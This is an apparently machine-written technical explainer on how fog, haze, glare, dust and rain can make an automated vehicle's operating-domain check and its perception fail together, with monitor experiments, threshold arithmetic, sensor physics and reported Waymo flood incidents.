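# Common-cause failure between operational design domain sensing and task perception

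## Operating limits, perception and the runtime check

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle without continuous help from a person. Today's systems can do this safely only in certain conditions, which the manufacturer specifies as the operational design domain. The system has to check while driving that these conditions still hold. Common-cause failure between operational design domain sensing and task perception occurs when one condition, typically fog, glare or heavy rain, causes both this check and the software that finds other road users to fail, so the check doesn't take the vehicle out of those conditions. This can happen without any part breaking, and the vehicle can continue at speed without a warning while its software reports an empty road.

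### The operational design domain

Engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition, from SAE International, an American engineering body, is the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed the system, including any limits on environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of BSI, the British standards body, repeats this definition. The entry *operational design domain* in the international vocabulary ISO 14812 adds the example of a system that drives only on fully access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather and with good lane markings.

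"Fair weather" is not something a computer can test, so a workable domain needs numbers. Take an invented motorway system with these limits: a divided carriageway without pedestrians, speeds up to 130 km/h, daylight, no snow or ice, and visibility of at least 200 metres. Visibility here has its meteorological sense, the distance at which a dark object's contrast against the horizon falls to a set threshold, usually 2% or 5%. The 200 metres follow from the speed. A car at 130 km/h that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 130 metres to stop, and it covers another 36 metres for each second before the brakes act. At 60 km/h the braking distance is only 28 metres, so the same car could tolerate much thicker fog by slowing down. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, ties speed to conditions in this way: the highest speed the system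 may use at any moment depends on its sensors and on the environment. (A visibility of 200 metres does not guarantee that a camera can pick out a pale grey car at 200 metres. The definition assumes a dark object.)

Many of the domain's limits exist because of weaknesses in the sensors. In *Practical guidance*, written for a safety programme at the University of York, Hawkins gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles, and advises manufacturers to include lighting conditions in the domain description for that reason. The domain then excludes low sun because the camera works poorly in it, but on many vehicles a camera is also the obvious instrument for detecting low sun.

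The domain check decides, at runtime, whether current conditions lie inside the operational design domain. Some laws already presuppose such a check. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, summarises French traffic rules as requiring an automated system to prompt the driver to take over when its conditions of use no longer hold, or when it predicts that they soon will not. The United Nations lane-keeping regulation lists bad weather among the events that call for such a handover. If the driver does not respond, the vehicle must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can mean coming to a stop. The United Nations rules for driver assistance, by contrast, allow that a system may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions, because the driver is expected to stay in control throughout.

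Fully automated vehicles have no such driver. A UN body adopted the first global rules for them on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft regulation on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. The original version does not include a taxonomy for describing the ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, so two manufacturers may continue to describe the same fog limit in different terms.

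### Why safety proofs are conditional

Task perception is the sensing and software that detect what the vehicle must react to, such as other road users, lanes and signals. Most current vehicles use a neural network for much of this, which changes what can be proved about them.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, set the problem out for an adaptive cruise control that takes the distance to the car ahead and the position in the lane from two neural networks. Write *x* for the true state of the vehicle (its position, speed and gap to the car ahead), *e* for the weather and light, *h*(*x*, *e*) for what perception reports, and *h\**(*x*) for what it ought to report. Control engineers have good tools for proving that a vehicle stays safe when the difference between *h* and *h\** has a known bound. A camera network comes with no such bound, and its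 error varies with rain, fog and light in ways that nobody can write down in advance. The proof therefore has to take a conditional form:

1. If *e* lies inside the domain, the perception error stays below a bound ε(*x*).
2. If the error stays below ε(*x*), the controller keeps the vehicle inside its set of safe states.

Engineers can prove the second step mathematically, but they have to support the first with data, and the first applies only while its "if" condition is true. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state the general rule in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that a guarantee about a model applies to the real machine only where the assumptions linking the two hold. They extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Only 8.5% of the labels they assigned were for sensing and perception, compared with 53.8% for the mathematical model,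 and they judged perception assumptions underspecified in the papers that promise safety.

In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), for example, Li, Yang and colleagues analysed a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and geometry turns them into a position estimate. The researchers varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun, sampled about 40,000 views, and fitted a "perception contract", which gives for each true position a region that should contain the position estimate. They then computed every path the aircraft could take if its estimates stayed in those regions. If any path left the safe approach corridor, they narrowed the range of lighting conditions and tried again. After twelve rounds they had a set of conditions under which the landing was provably safe, as long as the estimates stayed in the contract's regions.

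All 30 simulated landings inside the set of proven conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 outside the set violated it. At nearly normal ambient light, glare at certain sun angles washed out the runway markings and the network failed, but in dimmer ambient light the same sun angles helped. A domain limit on brightness alone would not have captured this interaction. The first step of the argument was only statistically true, since the contract covered 92.4% of the sampled estimates against a target of 90%. In a second case, a racing drone in simulated fog and darkness, 19 of 20 flights outside the proven conditions failed.

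A vehicle on the road cannot measure its perception error directly, because the error is the gap between the estimated and true states, and the vehicle does not know the true state. Miao and colleagues give this as the reason a contract cannot serve directly as a runtime monitor. Instead, they infer the set of states that could have produced an observation and let the controller act on the riskiest. This prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 simulated drives that had previously ended in one. They attribute the other 12 to cases in which the true state may have been outside the inferred set. Weather and light can, at least in principle, be measured directly, so the domain check has to establish whether the contract's "if" condition holds.

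### What a monitor can observe

Runtime monitors differ in what they check. An environment monitor compares the conditions around the vehicle with the stated limits. An internal-state monitor looks for unusual activity inside the perception network. A behaviour monitor examines what the system does or is about to do, such as whether a planned path keeps a safe distance from everything detected. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend monitoring both the environment and the vehicle to reduce the trust needed in any one learned component.

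Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built and compared several of these for a network that finds the runway in landing images. Their domain requires distinctive runway markings, an aircraft inside a defined approach cone, a fully visible runway, and clear daylight without fog or rain. Three monitors ran in series:

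- The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, which on a real flight would come from satellite navigation and inertial sensors.
- An image-statistics monitor computed brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in each picture, and rejected pictures with values rare in the training data.
- An internal-state monitor stored the range of values in the network's last layer during correct detections, and raised an alarm when new values fell outside.

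The domain forbids fog, but the domain monitor did not check the weather because the image collection had no weather records. That left the image-statistics monitor to detect fog, using the same images as the runway detector.

Behaviour monitors can also fail in fog. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, describe algorithms that pass on only those steering and braking commands that respect a safety envelope, without checking whether something upstream has gone wrong. This works against a bad plan, but if the car ahead is missing from the perceived scene, a path straight through that car will pass the check.

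Dario and colleagues observe that a domain written for the whole system also need not match the limits of the network's training data. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images fell inside their approach cone, and they discarded the rest. Conversely, a vehicle can be inside every stated limit while its camera delivers a scene unlike anything in the training set. In that case, the domain check correctly raises no alert, but perception may still fail.

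### Missed alarms and false alarms

If the monitor fails to raise an alarm when it should (a missed alarm), the vehicle keeps driving on perception that has failed. A false alarm, raised without cause, disrupts service by triggering a needless handover, a stop on a motorway that carries its own risks, or, for an aircraft, an abandoned approach.

Dario and colleagues define residual hazard as the share of all images on which the detector was wrong and the monitor accepted the image. Availability cost is the share on which the detector was right and the monitor rejected the image. Without monitors, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the ordinary test images. With all three monitors in series, the residual hazard fell to 10.5%, but the availability cost rose to 31.1%, a level they consider unfit for safety-critical use.

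They then added artificial fog to the images. The table restates their results as shares of the detector's failures and of its successes.

| Fog | Detector wrong | Failures missed, image statistics | Good images rejected, image statistics | Failures missed, internal state | Good images rejected, internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24% | 63% | 41% | 79% | 10% |
| Medium | 26% | 24% | 79% | 78% | 12% |
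| Heavy | 29% | 4% | 94% | 73% | 13% |

The image-statistics monitor did well in heavy fog by rejecting nearly everything. Those rejections were false alarms when judged by the detector's performance, since it was right on most of the images, but they were correct under the stated limits because the operational design domain excludes fog. The internal-state monitor rejected few good images but missed about three quarters of the failures at every level.

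The most important number for a safety argument is the conditional miss rate, the probability that the domain check raises no alarm given that out-of-domain conditions have made task perception fail. The "missed" columns only approximate this rate, because many of the failures in the table have some other cause. The detector failed on a fifth of the images even without added fog.

### Faults, performance limits and shared causes

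Car makers use two safety standards that divide failures by origin. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a flipped memory bit, a software deadlock or a broken sensor. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers performance limits, where the result is inadequate even though every component works as built. An outside circumstance, which the standard calls a triggering condition, exposes the limit. Fu and colleagues' examples include weather and glare. They also classified more than 2,500 disengagements (occasions when automated driving ended on a test vehicle) from the 2021 reports to California's vehicle regulator, and found that performance limits caused about five times as many as faults did. The ratio is approximate because the companies' descriptions are often vague.

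Fog falls under ISO 21448 because it limits a camera's performance without causing a fault. The camera still has power, delivers frames on time and passes its electrical diagnostics, but the light that reaches it no longer carries enough contrast. Adding a second copy of the part, the standard remedy for a fault, does little here because an identical camera on the same windscreen produces the same washed-out picture. The United Nations lane-keeping regulation addresses both problems by requiring a self-check that continuously monitors for system failures and the distance at which the sensors can still recognise a target.

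The washed-out second camera is an example of common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail because of one shared cause. Suppose someone sets two reliable alarm clocks but plugs both into the same socket. A power cut in the night will stop both. The socket is the coupling factor, meaning anything two components share that lets one cause reach both. A battery in the second clock removes that coupling, but both alarms will still go off late if the owner set the clocks from the same slow wristwatch.

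Task perception and the domain check can share a windscreen, a waveband or a set of training images. A check that uses the windscreen camera to judge whether that same camera can cope can be criticised as circular, and how much protection it adds depends on how often the check and task perception fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and to base any estimate of their correlation on experimental data where possible.

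## When a shared cause defeats the check

The charge of circularity amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. The safety guarantee holds only inside the operational design domain.
2. The vehicle has no evidence that it is inside the domain except the output of the domain check.
3. The check reads signals that the excluded conditions degrade.
4. Degraded signals make the check more likely to miss an exit from the domain.

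The conclusion is that the check fails when the vehicle needs it.

That conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. "More likely to miss" could mean that the miss rate rises from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, which could be acceptable in many safety cases. The premises do support a warning that a miss rate measured in good weather may not hold in bad weather. How much the rate rises depends on the weather and the design of the check.

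### Testing the premises

The first premise applies the rule from Li and colleagues that a proof covers the real vehicle only while its assumptions hold. When the assumptions are false, the proof shows neither that the vehicle is safe nor that it is unsafe. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, call such a guarantee void. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, criticise papers that treat "out of distribution" (unlike the training data) as another word for unsafe, since a system can cope with a scene that nobody planned for. Two of the simulated camera landings described earlier met the requirement even outside the proven conditions.

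Outside its domain, the vehicle loses mainly its fallback. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a system that has left its domain undetected and still drives normally. If something then breaks, the vehicle's ability to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre may depend on luck. Near the edge of the domain, a vehicle could cross back and forth many times without detecting it.

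In some cases there is evidence other than the check. A clock and a satellite position establish whether it is night, which road the vehicle is on and where the sun is. Fleet operators also use forecasts to decide when to pause service, and water on a lens cannot corrupt a decision made this way. *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, paused its Texas service in May 2026 because of forecast severe weather. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that the company agreed to do the same in San Francisco that November, ahead of heavy rain and very high tides.

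A forecast can arrive too late, though, or cover too wide an area to be useful. On 20 May, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove into a flooded road and got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo told AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that such alerts are "just one of the inputs" to its weather monitoring. Fog banks and blowing dust can be just as local and sudden, and the vehicle depends on its own sensors to detect them.

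Designers can choose whether the check uses degraded signals. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes a layout in which the monitor has its own sensing channel for conditions known to degrade the learned component, such as poor visibility. This layout helps only if engineers understand those conditions well enough. The paper also reports an objection by Jha and colleagues (2020), who expect the main system's perception to be better resourced and more capable than any monitor's, and conclude that the monitor should use the same inputs. This objection is stronger against a monitor that must detect other vehicles than against one that only has to measure visibility.

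Separate sensors are not enough if the check is itself a neural network. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) leaves neural detectors out of its comparison because a learned detector must itself be trained and assured, and would need its own operational design domain. Its method instead calculates the domain directly from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition becomes a point surrounded by a bell-shaped zone of influence, and a new condition counts as inside the domain if the combined influence of all the points reaches a set threshold. The same records always give the same domain, and there is no network to train. But the method still needs measured values as input, and if a camera supplies the visibility figure, fog can corrupt it before the calculation starts.

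The main objection to the circularity argument is to its last premise, that degraded signals make a miss more likely. Recognising fog and finding a car in fog are different tasks. A human driver who cannot make out the car ahead in fog can usually still tell that it is foggy. Finding the car requires detail that fog removes, while a fog detector can use the loss of that detail as evidence of fog.

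The fog experiment by Dario and colleagues partly supports this. Their image-statistics monitor missed far fewer failures in heavy fog than in light fog, partly because it rejected nearly everything, while thicker fog made little difference to their internal-state monitor. Hodge and colleagues similarly describe detectors across the field as having more trouble with inputs close to the training data than with inputs far from it. The concern is therefore weather that is bad enough to make perception fail but mild enough to pass the check.

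### Where the risk enters

A simple inequality separates the risk that circularity affects from the rest:

P(unsafe) ≤ P(unsafe and in domain) + P(unsafe, out of domain and check silent) + P(unsafe and alarm raised)

Here "unsafe" means that a dangerous event, such as a collision, happens during a fixed period of driving. Every such event falls under at least one term on the right, because the vehicle is either inside the domain or outside it, and if it is outside, the check has either raised an alarm or stayed silent. The sign is ≤ rather than = because an unsafe event that follows a false alarm inside the domain counts twice.

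*Unsafe and in domain* covers the errors that remain in permitted conditions, such as a pedestrian missed in clear daylight. Improving the domain check does not reduce this risk, because the check correctly raises no alarm in those conditions.

*Unsafe and alarm raised* covers failures after a warning, when the driver does not take over in time or the car stops in a live lane. Ruchkin and colleagues treat false alarms as safe and missed alarms as unsafe. That is reasonable for a machine that can pause without harm, but less so for a car on a motorway. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) accounts for harmful alarms with a measure called safety gain, which compares the system with and without its monitor. The measure ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the monitor has made the system more dangerous.

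Circularity concerns the term *unsafe, out of domain and check silent*. The term's size depends on how often the vehicle meets conditions that make perception fail, how often the check misses those conditions when perception has failed (the conditional miss rate), and how often an undetected failure leads to danger. An overall detection rate can hide the conditional miss rate. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 hours, of which 100 are outside the domain, and perception fails in 20 of those 100. If the check misses 5 of the 100, a tester reports 95% detection regardless of which hours were missed. If the misses are spread evenly, one of them coincides with failed perception, and the conditional miss rate is 1 in 20, or 5%. If a shared cause concentrates all five in the hours when perception failed, the rate is 25%. If all five fall in hours when perception worked, the rate is zero.

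### Thresholds and margins

Whether the domain check's misses coincide with failed perception depends largely on its alarm threshold. For example, a hypothetical vehicle's domain requires visibility of at least 150 metres, and its perception is adequate down to 80 metres. The domain check estimates visibility from the same camera that perception uses and raises an alarm when the estimate falls below 150 metres.

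Suppose first that fog causes errors of up to 20% in the visibility estimate. At a true visibility of 80 metres, the estimate is at most 96 metres, so the alarm sounds. It would already have sounded by the time visibility fell to 125 metres. Between 125 and 150 metres, the check can miss an exit from the domain, but perception still works. The fog degrades both functions, but this shared cause is harmless because the check trips well before perception fails.

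Suppose haze lit from behind by the sun doubles the visibility estimate. When the true visibility is 80 metres, the check reads 160 metres and does not trigger.

In general, let *F* be the visibility below which perception fails, *T* the alarm threshold, and *k* the estimated visibility divided by the true visibility. The alarm sounds when the true visibility is below *T*/*k*, so perception can fail without an alarm only if *k* is greater than *T*/*F*. Here *T*/*F* is 1.875, so the check tolerates an overestimate of up to 87.5%.

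| Condition | *k* | Perception fails below | Alarm sounds below | Perception fails with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fog, 20% overestimate | 1.2 | 80 m | 125 m | Never |
| Backlit haze | 2 | 80 m | 75 m | 75–80 m |
| Backlit haze that also impairs perception | 2 | 120 m | 75 m | 75–120 m |
| The same haze, threshold raised to 250 m | 2 | 120 m | 125 m | Never |

A doubled estimate alone leaves a gap of only five metres, but backlight is likely to impair perception as well. If perception now fails below 120 metres, the gap grows to 45 metres, because the shared cause both delays the alarm and makes perception fail sooner.

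Raising the threshold to 250 metres closes the gap, but automated driving would then end earlier than necessary in ordinary fog. With an accurate estimate, it would end when visibility fell to 250 metres, although the vehicle's perception works down to 80 metres. With a 20% underestimate, it would end at about 310 metres. An operator who finds this too restrictive will want to lower the threshold again, which would remove the margin against backlit haze.

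Average accuracy is a poor guide to this margin. The monitors of Ruchkin and colleagues estimate the probability that an assumption holds, and they are conservative if the estimate never exceeds the true frequency. Even this strict test pools all cases that receive the same estimate. If a monitor gives "95% likely to be in domain" for a thousand clear afternoons and two backlit, hazy scenes, the hazy scenes barely affect the result. The relevant measure for the vehicle is the largest overestimate in the conditions where perception fails.

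### Masked degradation

An overestimate that large usually requires the damaged data to look like good data. Masked degradation is a loss of sensing quality that leaves the data looking normal, as when a car fades out of the data and the road appears empty. Four kinds of bad conditions differ considerably in how normal they leave the data looking.

Dense uniform fog is the easiest condition to recognise in an image. The whole picture turns pale and flat, and the lane markings disappear a short way ahead, so a check that measures contrast can easily detect it. A check that uses only the list of objects found by the perception network can miss the fog, because fog can leave that list empty and so can a quiet road.

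Thin haze is harder to detect because it can hide a car 150 metres ahead while leaving the bonnet, the nearby road and the next car sharp. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image spanning 60 degrees, that car is about 20 pixels wide and 17 high, or less than 0.02% of the image, so its disappearance hardly changes any statistic computed over the whole image. Yet at 130 km/h, the vehicle needs about 150 metres to stop. An averaged contrast score is likely to miss thin haze, but a check can still detect it if it measures distant features whose normal appearance is known, such as signs or the horizon.

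A few lines of code can find the patch of saturated pixels that a low sun leaves in an image, but interpreting it is harder. Perception works well enough in many images that include the sun, so a check that raised an alarm at every bright patch would stop the vehicle on most clear evenings. In the simulated landings, the sun's angle alone did not predict a failure. In a masked version of this problem, the sun is just outside the frame and its light scatters off a dirty windscreen, lowering the contrast without producing a bright disc that the check could detect.

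Dust can hide a hazard most completely at night. By day, it pales the horizon and dulls the colours. At night most of the image is already black, so a stretch of road where dust has absorbed the headlights' beam looks much like an empty one. Thick dust close to the vehicle glows in the headlights and is easy to spot. A thinner cloud further away may only dim a pair of tail lights until they fall below the network's detection threshold, and a check trained on daytime fog is unlikely to react to that change.

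These differences depend on the check's input, so "fog" or "dust" is too coarse a label for a test. A fog detector's high score on dense fog is little evidence that it can detect haze at 150 metres.

### Alarms that come too late

A check can warn too late even if it uses an accurate sensor that perception does not share. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a vehicle crosses a 60-metre transition into a fog bank in 2 seconds. If visibility falls evenly over that stretch from 1,000 metres to 40, it drops below the 150-metre alarm threshold after 1.77 seconds and below perception's 80-metre limit after 1.92 seconds. The same thresholds leave a comfortable margin in slowly thickening fog, but here the margin is 0.15 seconds, or about 4 metres of road.

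Software delays can easily use that up. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng et al., 2023) gives the example of a perception module that runs at 10 frames per second and continuously fails to perceive an object. The vehicle keeps moving until the monitor detects the error, and if that takes too long, full braking no longer prevents the collision. A check that waits for five poor frames in a row to avoid false alarms adds about half a second, or 15 metres at 30 m/s.

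Braking takes far longer than this. At 5 m/s² the vehicle needs 6 seconds and 90 metres to stop, so even if an alarm sounded at the first trace of fog, the vehicle would stop 30 metres inside the densest part. It has to detect the fog bank before reaching it, or drive slowly where fog banks are likely. A separate instrument that samples the air at the bumper would detect the fog no earlier than the camera.

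A late check can also look like one defeated by a shared cause. Before its alarm sounds, the vehicle is already outside its domain and perception has failed, so each silent frame raises the measured conditional miss rate. A tester can tell the two problems apart by holding the fog constant. A late check will eventually raise its alarm, but a check that fails because of the fog will stay silent as long as the fog lasts.

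### The flooded road: detection without an adequate response

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, gives Waymo's account of a car that detected a hazard but drove on. On 20 April 2026, the unoccupied car was on a road with a 40 mph limit when it detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and it "proceeded at reduced speed". Claims Journal reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems.

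The car detected the water but did not respond to it adequately, so a second kind of sensor would only have confirmed what the software had already registered. If that detection counts as an alarm, the event belongs under *unsafe and alarm raised*, where the remedy is a rule that makes the car stop when it detects "possibly impassable" water. Waymo first narrowed the domain instead, adding weather restrictions and changing its maps to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher flood risk. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledged the recall on 11 May.

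The Atlanta car got stuck nine days later. Waymo's explanation was about the late weather alert and does not establish whether the car had detected the water, so the case is weak evidence for either kind of failure.

Stopping causes its own problems. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that during a storm in San Francisco on 18 November, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city described more than ten pull-overs in an hour and a half. Waymo then suspended service for the rest of the day.

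### The conditions for defeat

Circularity defeats the domain check when a vehicle can meet a condition in service for which all of the following are true:

- The condition lies outside the domain and makes task perception inadequate at the vehicle's current speed.
- It reaches the check through a coupling factor, such as a shared camera.
- It shifts the check's estimate towards "in domain" by enough to use up the margin between the alarm threshold and the point where perception fails. In the visibility example, this means that *k* exceeds *T*/*F*, with *F* measured in that same condition.
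- No other source of information, such as a forecast, a map or a clock, keeps the vehicle out of the condition or slows it down in time.

A shared camera shows only that the check and perception are coupled. It gives engineers a reason to look for a condition that also uses up the margin, but does not show that one exists. Using a different sensor for the check does not rule out such a condition if engineers set both functions' thresholds using the same clear-weather recordings. A useful test measures the check's error in the weather, light and dust in which perception begins to fail.

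## How fog, rain and glare act on each kind of sensor

Whether fog can disable the domain check and task perception together depends on the sensors that feed them. Vehicles use four main kinds of sensor, or modalities, to find objects at a distance. A camera records visible light. A lidar emits pulses of near-infrared laser light, usually at a wavelength of about 905 or 1,550 nanometres, and times the echoes. An automotive radar uses radio waves at about 77 GHz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. A thermal camera records heat radiation from objects, typically at 8 to 14 micrometres, so it works in complete darkness.

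Weather affects all four kinds of sensor, both in the air and on the sensor's cover. The effect in the air depends heavily on the wavelength, much more than the effect on the cover does.

### Fog

*FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with several densities of fog, computes each pixel of a foggy camera image with a standard formula from atmospheric optics:

*I* = *J*·*t* + *A*·(1 − *t*), where *t* = exp(−*βd*)

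Here *J* is the object's brightness in clear air, *A* is the brightness of the fog itself, *d* is the distance and *β* is the extinction coefficient, which rises with the density of the fog. A fraction *t* of the object's light reaches the camera, and the fog adds its own light. As distance increases, the brightness the camera records for any object approaches *A*.

The horizon is so far away that only *A* remains of it. Subtracting *A* from both sides gives *I* − *A* = (*J* − *A*)·*t*, so an object's contrast against the horizon falls with distance as

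*C* = *C*₀·exp(−*βd*)

If visibility *V* is defined by a 2% contrast threshold, then exp(−*βV*) = 0.02 and *V* ≈ 3.9/*β*, where *β* is the fog's extinction coefficient. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the fog lets through only a fraction exp(−2*βd*) of the signal from a target at distance *d*. The signal also weakens with distance, as it does in clear air.

When visibility is 50 metres, *β* is about 0.078 per metre. For a car 30 metres ahead, about 10% of the contrast and about 1% of the lidar signal survive. At 50 metres, the figures are 2% and 0.04%. A lidar can detect very faint echoes, while a camera has to find the remaining contrast against bright light scattered by the fog, so a percentage ten times lower doesn't make the lidar ten times worse than the camera.

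If the definition uses a 5% threshold, *V* is about 3.0/*β*, and a visibility of 50 metres leaves 17% of the contrast and almost 3% of the lidar signal at 30 metres. A domain limit that gives visibility in metres without the threshold therefore leaves the lidar signal at that distance uncertain by a factor of three.

The contrast law also assumes that the car appears against the horizon, but most cars appear against the road. Suppose the visibility is 50 metres and the fog has a brightness of 1, the road 0.3 and the car 0.6. In clear air the car is twice as bright as the road, a contrast of 100%. At 30 metres in this fog, the contrast is about 3% instead of the 10% given by the law, because the fog's own light covers both car and road. If sunshine doubles the brightness of the fog without brightening the car or the road, the contrast falls to about 1.6%, although the visibility is still 50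 metres.

For lidar, the main omission is backscatter, the light that droplets send back to the sensor. A droplet cloud close to the lidar can return a stronger echo than a car further away. For *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* (2022), Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues recorded data from three lidars on a German airfield over six months, using painted boards 50, 58 and 66 metres away as targets. A small roof kept most of the water off the sensor covers, so the results mainly show the effects of conditions in the air. One lidar began to report false points in empty air when visibility fell below 2,500 metres and another when it fell below 800 metres, while the third reported almost none in any fog. The researchers attribute such differences to the manufacturers' signal processing, since all three lidars work on the same principle at similar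 wavelengths.

All three began to lose the boards rapidly at a visibility of around 2,000 metres. The two-way formula predicts that about three quarters of the signal from the furthest board should survive in such thin fog. But a lidar reports a point only if the echo exceeds a detection threshold, so a modest loss can remove a target completely. (The 2,000 metres are approximate, because the fog instrument averaged over a minute and pointed away from the lidars' field of view.)

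The National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office ran radars, lidars and cameras around the clock at a site in England from January 2022 to March 2024. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) reports results for selected days. During one fog in August 2022, the strength of the lidar echoes rose with visibility up to about 750 metres and then levelled off. But the number of points on the lidar target was highest when the fog was thickest, possibly because the wet surface scattered more light. A domain check that counted the points on a known object would have rated conditions as better in the fog.

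A lidar at 1,550 nanometres is also exposed to this shared cause. Fog droplets measure about 1 to 40 micrometres, and *FogDrive* notes that they strongly attenuate light at both lidar wavelengths, around 900 and 1,550 nanometres. Eye-safety limits allow stronger pulses at 1,550 nanometres, but water also absorbs more of that light. The lidar measurements in this section come from sensors at around 900 nanometres, so they don't apply directly to 1,550-nanometre sensors.

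Radar waves pass through fog almost without loss because they are at least a hundred times longer than the droplets are wide. *FogDrive* therefore leaves its radar data unchanged in fog. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), which tests combinations of sensors in simulated bad weather, leaves its radar data unchanged in both fog and rain because its authors know of no validated model of radar degradation and don't want to add an artificial effect.

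That is reasonable for fog in the air, but it leaves out water on the sensor's cover. In a fog that Smith and colleagues recorded in March 2022, visibility stayed low for hours while the radar signal from three reflectors steadily weakened. The researchers attribute the decline to water building up on the sensor and the reflectors. When the fog ended, the signals from the reflectors at 71 and 225 metres recovered, but the one at 175 metres stayed low. Fog can therefore affect radar through condensation, and testing a system only on the two simulated datasets would not expose it to this effect.

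Thermal cameras use wavelengths between those of lidar and radar. These are several times longer than most haze particles, so thermal cameras can work well in haze. But many fog droplets are about as large as the wavelength, and dense fog can absorb and scatter thermal radiation almost as strongly as it does visible light. A thermal camera has to sit outside the windscreen because ordinary glass blocks thermal radiation. This removes the windscreen as a coupling factor, but the wipers don't protect the camera.

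### Rain

Raindrops can be several millimetres wide, which is close to the radar's wavelength, so rain weakens radar much more than fog does. On 20 October 2022, rain at the English site peaked at 112 mm/h. Smith and colleagues found that the radar return from a reflector at 175 metres fell by 0.157 decibels for each additional millimetre of rain per hour, or 1.6 decibels at 10 mm/h and about 16 at 100 mm/h. The largest drop was 20 decibels, which left 1% of the power and almost hid the reflector, although some hail fell at the same time.

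In clear air, a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. An object that is just detectable at 175 metres in dry weather would therefore remain detectable to at least 160 metres in rain of 10 mm/h. A loss of 20 decibels would reduce the 175 metres to 55.

On the German airfield, the lidars' detection of the boards began to decline at a rainfall rate of about 10 mm/h. One lidar stopped detecting all three boards at around 50 mm/h. The other two detected the boards at 50 and 58 metres throughout and lost only the one at 66 metres, at around 70 mm/h. Rain also produced false points. One lidar began to produce them at 3 mm/h, and at 59 mm/h more than a fifth of its beams returned a point from the empty air in front of the boards.

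A second experiment gave a stranger result. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, measured lidar echoes from a car 40 metres away and calculated the greatest distance at which the lidar could detect it:

| Rain rate | Detectable distance | Resulting speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 174 m | 60 km/h |
| 2.5 mm/h | 90 m | 41 km/h |
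| 8 mm/h | 105 m | 43 km/h |
| 16 mm/h | 120 m | 47 km/h |

The lightest rain reduced lidar range the most, so a vehicle using these limits would speed up as the rain got heavier. The layer of water on the car may have mattered more than the rain in the air. Either way, a domain limit in millimetres of rain per hour does not reliably predict lidar range.

A lidar point cloud can look almost unchanged and still mislead the perception software. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, added simulated rain to recordings from 123 clear-weather road scenes and searched for the likeliest disturbances that would make the software lose a vehicle or badly mispredict its path. At rain rates of 5 to 15 mm/h, the search found failures in 32% of cases, compared with 22% for random sampling. In a separate example without a rain model, removing 15 points from the front of one vehicle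 turned its estimated heading by almost 180 degrees. These figures come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't show how often rain causes failures on the road.

Drops on the glass degrade camera images more than rain in the air does. In a lighter rain at the English site, below 7 mm/h, image sharpness held steady for about half an hour, then began to vary widely as drops formed on the camera's window. At times the images were less sharp than in the much heavier rain earlier that day. The radar, lidar and camera all took time to recover after the heavy rain ended.

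Water on the window impairs a thermal camera too, since even a thin film blocks thermal radiation. Rain also brings wet surfaces closer to the same temperature, which reduces the contrast between them.

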